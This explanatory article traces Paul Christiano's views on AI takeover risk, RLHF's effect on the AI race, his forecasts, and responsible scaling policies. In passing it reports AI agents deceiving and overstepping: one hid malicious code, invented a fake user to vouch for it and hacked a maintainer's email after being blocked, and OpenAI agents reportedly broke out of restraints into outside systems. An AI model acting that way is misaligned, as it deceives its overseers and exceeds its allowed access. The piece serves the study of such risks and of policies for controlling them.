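# Paul Christiano on racing, responsible scaling and whether AI labs can credibly halt

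## Who Christiano is and what the dispute is about

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, even when nobody can check the work. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT, and he founded and heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He believes that AI systems may soon escape human control permanently, and since 2023 he has argued publicly about what the companies building them should do.

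Those companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI and across the industry worry that very rapid self-improvement by AI is at odds with safe development. A lab whose leaders share this worry could stay at the frontier, hoping that a careful developer there does more good than the careless one that would replace it. It could hold back alone and let its rivals overtake it. Or it could ask governments for rules that bind every developer, but it would still have to decide what to do until those rules arrive. Holding back is hard because of an attitude that Christiano described in a November 2026 lecture as "if I don't do this, someone else will", according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Every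 lab can reason this way, and the result is a race that few of them would have chosen.

Christiano's position combines parts of each option. He thinks labs can do a good deal on their own by slowing down where necessary, publishing evidence about risk and working towards shared standards. He also thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Critics doubt that these parts fit together. They argue that a lab that keeps pace with its rivals also pushes them to move faster, and that a lab is least likely to keep a promise to stop when it would lose the most by stopping.

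### How RLHF works

Suppose a developer wants a model that summarises contracts. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary, but most people can tell a better one from a worse one, and RLHF uses those judgments in three steps.

1. The model writes two summaries of the same lease, and a person picks the better one. People do this for a great many pairs.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each summary a score. In the usual formula, if summary A scores *a* and summary B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
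3. The first model then practises. It writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of summary more likely. No person has to read these.

In the same example, if the people comparing summaries are in a hurry and do not read the lease, they will prefer a fluent summary that omits the penalty for moving out early to a clumsy one that mentions it. The reward model then learns to score fluency highly, and the first model learns to produce it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted Christiano's November lectures, made the general point there that producing answers that people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men regard RLHF as a temporary band-aid.

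RLHF also matters to the dispute because it began as safety research but turned out to make AI products much more useful, so its inventors may have hastened what they feared. Christiano has tried to estimate how large this effect was.

### Roles and interests

According to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him in 2021 for the podcast AXRP, Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He left in 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. In 2022, he and Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started a team there to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Barnes spun the team out as METR in December 2023, according to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*. METR is now one of the main outside organizations that evaluate frontier models.

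In 2023 Christiano also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him that the trust's members choose the majority of Anthropic's board in the long run. Christiano answered that he would be unhappy if Anthropic alone decided to hand the future to some AI system, and that he did not want to make such a decision personally either. That same year he praised Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy and was leading the push for labs to adopt such policies, in which a developer states which protections each level of capability requires and when it will pause for lack of them.

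After that he entered government as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation board on 9 September 2026. He serves on its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). When he was appointed, OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of their restraints and got into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026).

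Christiano has therefore had a formal part in overseeing two rival labs, which readers should know when weighing his assessments of either. His praise of Anthropic raises the usual concern about praise from an insider. OpenAI is a less simple case. He wrote on joining that his arrival neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, that the industry "including OpenAI" was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. OpenAI does not gain commercially when a board member says such things and then, two months later, calls for a halt to some of its research. But his presence may help its reputation, and his advice that outsiders trust only what they can verify applies to his own committee too.

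### What an AI takeover would be

Christiano began the Hinton Lectures, a yearly series of public talks in Toronto, by defining AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a world in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. A US president who wanted to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, for instance because the planet no longer suited humans. Even if everyone lived, he would count it as the end of human self-determination. His takeover figures are therefore not estimates of extinction, though news reports sometimes confuse the two.

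Christiano now describes a faster version of how humans might lose control to AI systems than the mostly slow one he gave Filan in 2021. In the 2021 version, people hand their work to AI systems because nothing else does it as efficiently, until the systems greatly outnumber people and run most of the militaries that matter. He compared this to having ten bad employees for every living human. By the time people want the work back, the systems can refuse. He did not rule out violence, but by default he expected humans to gradually understand less of what was going on, like a very rich person whose instructions never seem to lead to anything.

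Christiano's main short-term worry in 2026 is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces more and better AI systems, which in turn find further improvements. In a September statement, he estimated that full automation of AI research was several months to several years away. He wrote that the six months after that point could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. He called the evidence for such a strong feedback loop very uncertain, because diminishing returns or a shortage of computing power might weaken it.

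Speed alone would not produce a takeover, because the systems would also have to pursue goals their makers did not intend. Christiano argues that training could produce such goals. Developers reward agents for results, and an agent that has learned to collect reward may find that deceiving or disobeying people helps. His example in Toronto, which Field describes, was a test by the UK AI Security Institute earlier in 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. This is good evidence that a current agent will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence about takeover, because the agent was still working on the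 challenge its evaluators had set.

### The forecasts

Christiano has put numbers on all this several times, and hardly any two of them measure the same thing.

| Date and source | Event | Within | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, Filan | AI makes most human work much faster | 10, 20 and 40 years | None | 5–10%, 25% and 50% |
| 2023, Patel | AI is capable of building a Dyson sphere | By 2030 and by 2040 | None | 15% and 40% |
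| September 2026, Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year and 3 years | All things considered | 4% and 15% |
| November 2026, Wells | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026, second interview with Patel | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowing | About one in three |
| The same interview | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |

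In 2021 he also told Filan that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, averaged over futures in which alignment succeeds and futures in which it fails. He put the loss from complete failure at close to 100%, so the figure is close to a probability of catastrophe, though it also includes partial failures.

The 2023 figures are the easiest to misread because Patel had asked about a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects the energy of a star. Christiano took the question to be about a civilisation with roughly a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and gave a 15% chance of this by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He said that getting there by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, so his 15% was in effect a forecast of roughly human-level AI by about 2027. He had little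 confidence in the numbers, which were six to nine months old and which he called "pretty made up". When Patel took him through the components, he noticed that they pointed to about 60% by 2040 instead of 40%. The lack of a trend to extrapolate held him back, as AI systems had so far given little proof that they could do very useful intellectual work.

By September 2026 he was forecasting loss of control itself, over the next one to three years. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and that he had no model behind them. A steady risk of 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so his estimate of 15% means that he expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first.

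In November, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. He also said that the takeover risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them much.

Part of the jump since September comes from the estimates' different conditions. The "all things considered" estimate includes futures where labs or governments slow down. The coin-flip and one-in-three estimates exclude those futures, so they should be higher even if Christiano had learned nothing new in between. The one-year takeover figures, 4% and "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", are less directly comparable than they look, because the second is a statement about orders of magnitude. On that scale, 4% is already closer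 to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The "about 10%" in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than what Christiano said.

Wording does not explain the whole difference. Christiano told Patel that these things had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", and Constantin names two developments he cited. One was a run of hundreds of mathematical results in about a month from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, the sort of intellectual work he had found missing in 2023. The other was a METR finding about Anthropic, most likely the one in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about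 twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup.

The low end of that range would be a modest speed-up, while the high end would make an intelligence explosion within a year or two much more plausible. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and METR's researchers wrote that much of what they saw could plausibly be read in several ways. METR grew out of a team that Christiano helped start, so its finding is not fully independent support for his view.

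## Does safety research speed up the race?

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics complained that this work, which was meant to make AI safer, had mostly made it easier to sell. If they were right, the problem extended beyond RLHF, because most research that gets AI systems to do what people want also gives companies a reason to build more of them.

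### Why he built it

Christiano did not expect RLHF to be enough. People would struggle to judge the consequences of what a powerful system did, and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. He hoped later methods would deal with these problems. One was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help a person judge work that the person could not judge alone, and those judgments train the next assistant. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in what might go wrong afterwards. A working version of RLHF would show them that such training was practical.

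He also thought that researchers learn more from building a system than from arguing about one. Someone who warns that RLHF will fail subtly persuades few people if nobody has built it or seen it fail. Many later methods also reuse the main part of RLHF, a model that learns from a costly overseer what counts as a good answer. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, builds directly on it.

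Christiano wanted RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he later judged both timelines about two and a half times too optimistic. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of his colleagues started putting it into products.

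Christiano warned readers not to treat progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. In his view, making a chatbot more pleasant didn't count as alignment progress, because research had to help with an important failure, such as a model that doesn't give users information it seems to have.

### The charge of acceleration

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI revenue at the time, in reply to the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He said developers could get nearly as far with supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples, and some cruder fixes. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but he thought companies would have built it by then anyway. He also pointed out that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. He thought holding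 back research that makes AI do what people want was a bad way to slow AI down, and compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

These replies also limit his own case. If companies would have built RLHF once they needed it, the world would have got its safety benefits without him, only later. Christiano accepted this, but claimed that the early work gave safety researchers a head start on "the next thing". Judging the work then means weighing how far it brought dangerous AI forward against what safety researchers did with their head start.

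In the comments under the post, he conceded a serious weakness in the case for that benefit. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to build RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, and it is hard to see what the head start achieved in the years before such models existed.

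### Days, weeks or months

Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote with what he called wild guesses about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He guessed that this work put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He also guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He added that the acceleration was in some sense big for one person, and that it would be wrong to dismiss it.

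Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, thought ChatGPT had a far larger effect. He compared it to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what large companies spent internally, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Another commenter thought the total was too high and guessed that the major companies would invest closer to $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of nearly 7%.

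Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. Since 2–5% of a year is about one to two and a half weeks, he was assuming that extra investment speeds up progress less than proportionally. After accounting for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

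Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would go to people trying directly to build human-level AI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as an average dollar of AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from his other reason, a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after reports that it was the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

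Both ranges estimate ChatGPT's total impact, not the share due to RLHF or to Christiano himself, who had left OpenAI almost two years before the release. Habryka attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his original figures. Christiano attributed much less to it, and thought the stronger argument against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place.

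Both men suspected that counting weeks missed something more important. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field probably mattered more than the timing. Habryka feared a race between Google and Microsoft, because he considered them less careful than the existing labs and thought they would make regulation harder. A commenter objected that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford. Nobody in the exchange quantified these effects, which leaves a serious gap in both men's estimates. A lab can offset a few weeks of acceleration by pausing, but it cannot remove a new competitor, and each competitor gives every other lab another reason not to pause.

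### Would ChatGPT have worked without RLHF?

The two men disagree about RLHF mostly because they disagree about whether supervised training would have done as well. Christiano pointed to OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF and came out days before ChatGPT. Comparisons he had seen showed that the RLHF model was a real but modest improvement. He credited ChatGPT's success to an easy chat interface and to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought GPT-4 would have surprised people anyway.

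The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training between the two models. OpenAI had also already trained text-davinci-002 on human ratings of the model's own outputs, so the comparison shows the difference between two ways of using human feedback, not how a chatbot would have done without any.

Habryka thought he had better evidence when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

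Another suggestion in the thread, which fits both sides' evidence, is that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. Tests of average quality would then show a small gain, as Christiano said, but the gain would be large for a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot. If so, he was right about the technology but probably wrong about its commercial importance.

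Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities. He cites an OpenAI result from before ChatGPT, in which people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Ngo adds that the larger model had received supervised training, which he takes from a figure in OpenAI's paper, although the sentence he quotes has only "GPT-3". This matters because if the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows only that RLHF beats no fine-tuning, which Christiano never disputed.

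Ngo's evidence about who else would have built RLHF is stronger. Christiano had said that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, would obviously have done this "or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had asked him to, which Christiano doubted. DeepMind built its own RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, but Irving led that work after moving there from OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI too. So at all three labs, the people who would supposedly have built RLHF anyway belonged to the same small community, and many of them told themselves that the others would build it if they didn't.

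This does not show that the rest of the industry would have missed the idea for long. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying that he had expected RLHF to fail because it "seemed too easy", and that a real chatbot turned out to need it. Other engineers are likely to try an easy method that works well. The community's restraint might have delayed RLHF by months, but a delay of many years is hard to believe.

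### Alignment as part of the product

In the October 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked whether an authoritarian government could use published alignment methods to make AI systems loyal to itself, and Christiano agreed that it could. He described AI as a basket of technologies, one of which is getting the system to do what its user wants, and said that improving that part also contributes to all the other harms of AI. Even a dictator today needs many people to cooperate, and obedient AI systems could remove that need.

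Christiano said that if alignment were bad enough, people would not build AI systems, so poor alignment does give society some protection. But he considered it one of the least efficient ways to get that protection. On that view, a policymaker who wants less AI should first restrict computing power or the most capable models, and leave alone alignment work, the one part of AI development that also reduces the risk of takeover. Christiano acknowledged that someone who thinks AI does more harm than good even without a takeover could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

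Patel then asked how the harms of alignment research could ever outweigh its benefits, if the reason for wanting slower AI is to leave more time for alignment. Christiano replied that they could not if that were the only reason, but that governments, companies and the public are also preparing for AI in other ways, and research that speeds up AI leaves less time for those preparations.

### What a year's delay is worth

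The harm from losing that time depends on when it is lost. Christiano made this argument in July 2023 in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, where he defended publishing test results for language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. He argued that if developers neglect some promising part of AI, they build up an overhang, which is unused potential that later makes progress faster and more abrupt. He compared it to dry tinder. Improving agents early uses up easy discoveries that a richer industry would otherwise make in a rush later.

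Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. If *c* is the number of days regained later and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day in 2023, the net gain from one day of acceleration is *cv* − 1. His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. With *v* still at 2, the world gains 0.8 of a day at *c* = 0.9 and loses one day at *c* = 0. The acceleration could therefore be good or bad on his estimates, and he called the sign ambiguous. He was more confident about publishing test results, whose benefits he put at 5–10 times the harm from acceleration, because developers and governments that underestimate AI prepare for it badly.

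Christiano valued time later in AI development more than earlier time because safety researchers would then have the real problem in front of them, such as deception in systems capable of it. He expected technical work on risk to grow enormously as the systems became dangerous, and he thought governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought the few days the world lost because of him around 2018 did little harm, since so little work on AI risk was being done each week.

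This argument is weak where it assumes that preparation speeds up as AI improves. If a parliament needs three years to pass a law regardless of what AI can do, losing a day in 2018 does as much harm as losing any other day. Christiano discussed a version of this objection, that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would do it anyway. He answered that both the amount and the quality of such research had risen as AI improved.

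In October he applied the same reasoning to a delay. He told Patel that if the world slowed AI by a year, it would lose half or perhaps two-thirds of that year to catch-up growth, as developers later made the easy discoveries faster. The net delay would be four to six months. He still thought a pause at that point would be good, but this does not follow from his July guess that later time is worth twice as much. Under that guess, the six to eight months lost would cancel or outweigh the twelve gained. For the pause to come out ahead whether six or eight months are lost, a later month has to be worth less than one and a half times a present one.

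The two positions are compatible if time had become more valuable, which is roughly what Christiano said. People were preparing for AI much faster than they had before ChatGPT, so a pause in 2023 would have been worth more than one in 2021. But he thought a pause would be worse than none if chip makers kept expanding during it, because developers would come out of it with a large stock of unused hardware. He doubted that Nvidia could keep expanding without customers.

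Ngo distrusts this reasoning. Safety researchers have used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public awareness of what AI can do, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would slow progress later. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always something that no safety researcher has yet decided to work on. Hardware was the best remaining candidate, and AI companies have since raised enormous sums to buy it. Christiano and others now also take seriously the possibility that better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Ngo argues that if such an explosion is coming, advancing AI to use up spare hardware has brought it closer.

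The objection is strong against anyone who uses the argument for every input at once, which Christiano did not quite do. He wrote in a footnote that the days given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings the outcome forward by a day, and that the number is negative for better computing hardware. Still, he chose *c* and *v* by intuition, and small changes in either reverse the answer, so a researcher who wants to do a piece of work can nearly always find values that justify it.

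### How the bet looks in 2026

When Christiano defended language model agents in 2023, he expected them to stay fairly safe because they worked in steps that people could read and would approve of. He thought they could become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, that is, before they learned to collect reward in ways their developers did not intend. By September 2026 he was writing that the industry trains its agents "to get as much reward as they can", which made them the kind of system he had hoped they would replace. He also wrote that recent incidents showed the danger was more than theoretical. In one incident, an agent invented a user to vouch for its malicious code.

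RLHF is only partly to blame, because much of the reward now comes from whether an agent completes a task rather than from people comparing answers. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) sees the danger in this task-based reward. He argues that enough training on the results of long tasks will favour agents that seek power and resources, because these help with almost any task. He had earlier put the chance of this ending in catastrophe at 20–25%. But RLHF helped make reinforcement learning a normal step in building a language model, and Ngo finds it odd that people who feared reinforcement learning pioneered this.

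The basic fixes have held up better than the plan to move beyond them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, a successor to RLHF never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. According to Patel, Christiano said in November 2026 that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

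The world would not necessarily be safer if nobody had done safety research. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, disputes the argument that labs would have to slow down if they could not align their models. He thinks they would use crude tricks that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Christiano made much the same point about RLHF in 2023. "Prosaic" alignment means aligning systems built with today's methods, and *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) traces the approach to an essay Christiano published in 2016. Halberstadt does not expect it to work on superintelligence, but he wants it to keep AI systems trustworthy long enough to solve that harder problem themselves. He is encouraged that AI aligned only in this way has already proved the Riemann hypothesis.

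Christiano told Patel that this is also the hope during an intelligence explosion. The hope is much more realistic for mathematics than for alignment, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody yet knows how to check whether a superintelligence has the goals its makers intended.

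## How a responsible scaling policy is meant to work, and why he wants regulation

As long as nobody can check a powerful system's goals, a lab needs a rule for when to stop building more powerful ones. For this, Christiano proposed the responsible scaling policy (RSP) in 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, credited him with much of the design in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published that September. The next month he defended the idea in a post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, and in his interview with Patel.

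He thought GPT-4 and its rivals posed little catastrophic risk, so labs did not yet have to handle them very carefully. But labs had to notice when this changed and decide beforehand how they would respond.

### From a threat to a pause

The policy Christiano described to Patel has five steps. Anthropic had just published such a policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its best model at ASL-2. Its plans for securing an ASL-3 model show how the steps work together.

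1. Name a threat. Terrorists might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the model to help them build a biological weapon.
2. Measure the capability. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months, and also whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts gains from better training methods as well as from more hardware.
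3. Set a threshold. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of such an attack, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. This includes a model that would get there with extra training costing less than 1% of the original, since a thief could do that training too and could use it to remove the model's refusals.
4. State the protection required. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights so well that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal them, and even a state could do so only at significant expense.
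5. Pause if the protection is missing. If a test sounds the alarm and the security is not ready, Anthropic stops training. It resumes when the security is in place, or when closer analysis shows that the test was too cautious. If the model has already passed the threshold, the company locks down the weights and its executives decide whether to delete them.

Because a model can grow between tests, Anthropic wanted to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the threshold, grow fourfold before the next test, and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at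 the time. The problem is serious for more dangerous models, because without a known buffer nobody can say whether a pause would begin in time.

Christiano told Patel that security had to come early because a leak would undermine the other measures. Patel objected that by pausing over a dangerous model, a lab would be telling China what to steal. Christiano answered that the lab didn't have to announce what it had built, and could raise its protections before any model needed them. This would help keep the weights safe, but outsiders could not check a pause that nobody announced.

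### What he praised and what he missed

Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction. He liked that it named test results that would trigger action, and he put the chance that they would trigger it before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He also liked the concrete security goal, and the rule that Anthropic had to define ASL-4, with its board's approval, before scaling past ASL-3.

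He found the tests "extremely rough and preliminary", and the autonomy tests show why. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, such as setting up a fake copy of its own service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered a warning. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing a given task (1 − 0.9^10), and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. One round of tests would therefore miss a model at the level Anthropic had in mind nearly a quarter of the time.

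These autonomy tests also had to serve as a proxy for the danger that worries Christiano most in 2026, a model that could automate AI research. He told Patel he was unsure how a policy should treat such a model, and that the autonomy tests would give an early warning and let labs settle the question later. Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

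Christiano also wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security and independent oversight of changes to the policy. The board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the only other requirement was that they be published. Christiano was a member of that trust but evidently did not think consulting it was enough.

His last complaint was that ASL-4 was vague. Anthropic had only sketched it, and the sketch included an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. Christiano described to Patel what evidence a lab might offer. It could put a model in situations where the model could do harm, and show that the model could not tell these tests from real use. He expected this to stop working once models were capable enough. Researchers could also try to create a deceptive model on purpose. For example, they could train a model to want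 paperclips, teach it all about how its training works, and then train it to collect apples. If it went back to paperclips once it believed the training was over, they would have a real case of deception to test their detection methods on. He called this a very hard project.

Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. ARC Evals suggested a broader exception, under which a lab could continue if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The lab would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. This is more honest than quietly dropping the policy, but it lets a lab keep scaling in the kind of race that makes a pause most necessary.

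### Could good policies cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano nevertheless wrote that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could cut risk "dramatically", perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought that realistic requirements would then lead labs either to manage the danger or to pause. In the comments he said he was "absolutely imagining international coordination", including export controls against countries that refused to join. His estimate therefore assumes a worldwide system of enforced rules, and is little guide to what one lab's policy would achieve.

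He also thought a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk. A 10% risk of extinction, for example, would fall to 1%, and he found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". He was willing to drop the name for this reason.

One commenter called the tenfold claim "wild". They thought that the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and that a few more years of work would rarely change it. They forecast that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%.

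Christiano replied that a very good RSP would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He thought a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would put far more effort into alignment than a careless one, perhaps a thousand times more. If that effort still failed, he saw perhaps a 50% chance of holding off AI for many years, until other technologies or institutions changed the situation. The standards only had to catch more than 90% of the cases where a system was unsafe, not sort every system correctly.

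These figures leave very little room for error. A tenfold cut means removing 90% of the risk, so standards that miss one dangerous case in ten could use up the remaining 10%. Worlds where alignment stays unsolved despite all the extra effort make the target harder to reach. If a share *h* of the risk comes from those worlds, and there is a 50% chance of holding off in them, *h*/2 of the original risk remains. If *h* is 20%, the cut can be tenfold only if everything works perfectly in all the other worlds. Christiano was sympathetic to the idea that more than 10% of the risk comes from worlds where developers would need a qualitatively different kind of AI, though he thought good RSPs might push them towards it.

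The commenter first guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove about 5% of the risk, and later raised this to about 20%. Another participant pointed out that safety rules for nuclear power, medicines and workplaces may have cut harm tenfold or more. The commenter then raised their estimate for strong AI regulation from a factor of about 1.15 (a 13% cut) to about 1.25 (a 20% cut). In March 2026, the commenter added a note that they no longer agreed with their treaty forecast, but gave no new figure.

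The estimate leaves out some risks. Christiano had elsewhere put a 15% chance on humanity going badly wrong in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. When a commenter asked whether an RSP would help with this, he said it would not, and that very few AI policies would.

### Why he wants governments involved

Christiano argued that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation because some developers will not adopt them, nobody has adequate power to oversee those who do, and the public should demand more safety than companies will choose for themselves. He thought a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating AI in 2023. Such a state might require better protections before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast the computing power used in training could grow.

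But he expected voluntary policies to make such laws more likely. They would show legislators what labs already do, make it normal to say that AI might need serious precautions, and give critics something specific to attack. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. The charge of regulatory capture, that companies would use RSPs to shape the law in their own favour, is therefore especially important, because if it is true, his own argument counts against RSPs.

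One critic made that charge strongly, arguing that Anthropic had invented its own framework for managing risk, ignored established and more comprehensive ones, and would now lobby governments to adopt it. The critic called the policies "safety-washing", a way for a company to look careful while it keeps scaling. Christiano's post had already answered part of this. He wrote that people who knew more about policy than he did mostly told him RSPs would help, and that where he had seen them discussed, the likely alternative was less action. Another commenter thought the value of RSPs depended on whether the labs meant well. Christiano replied that outsiders did not need to settle this, and could ask whether a policy would work if followed, whether anybody checked, and which labs had no policy.

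People did start making such comparisons. The British government asked companies for their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. A critic concluded in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* that none were close to adequate but some were "importantly better than others".

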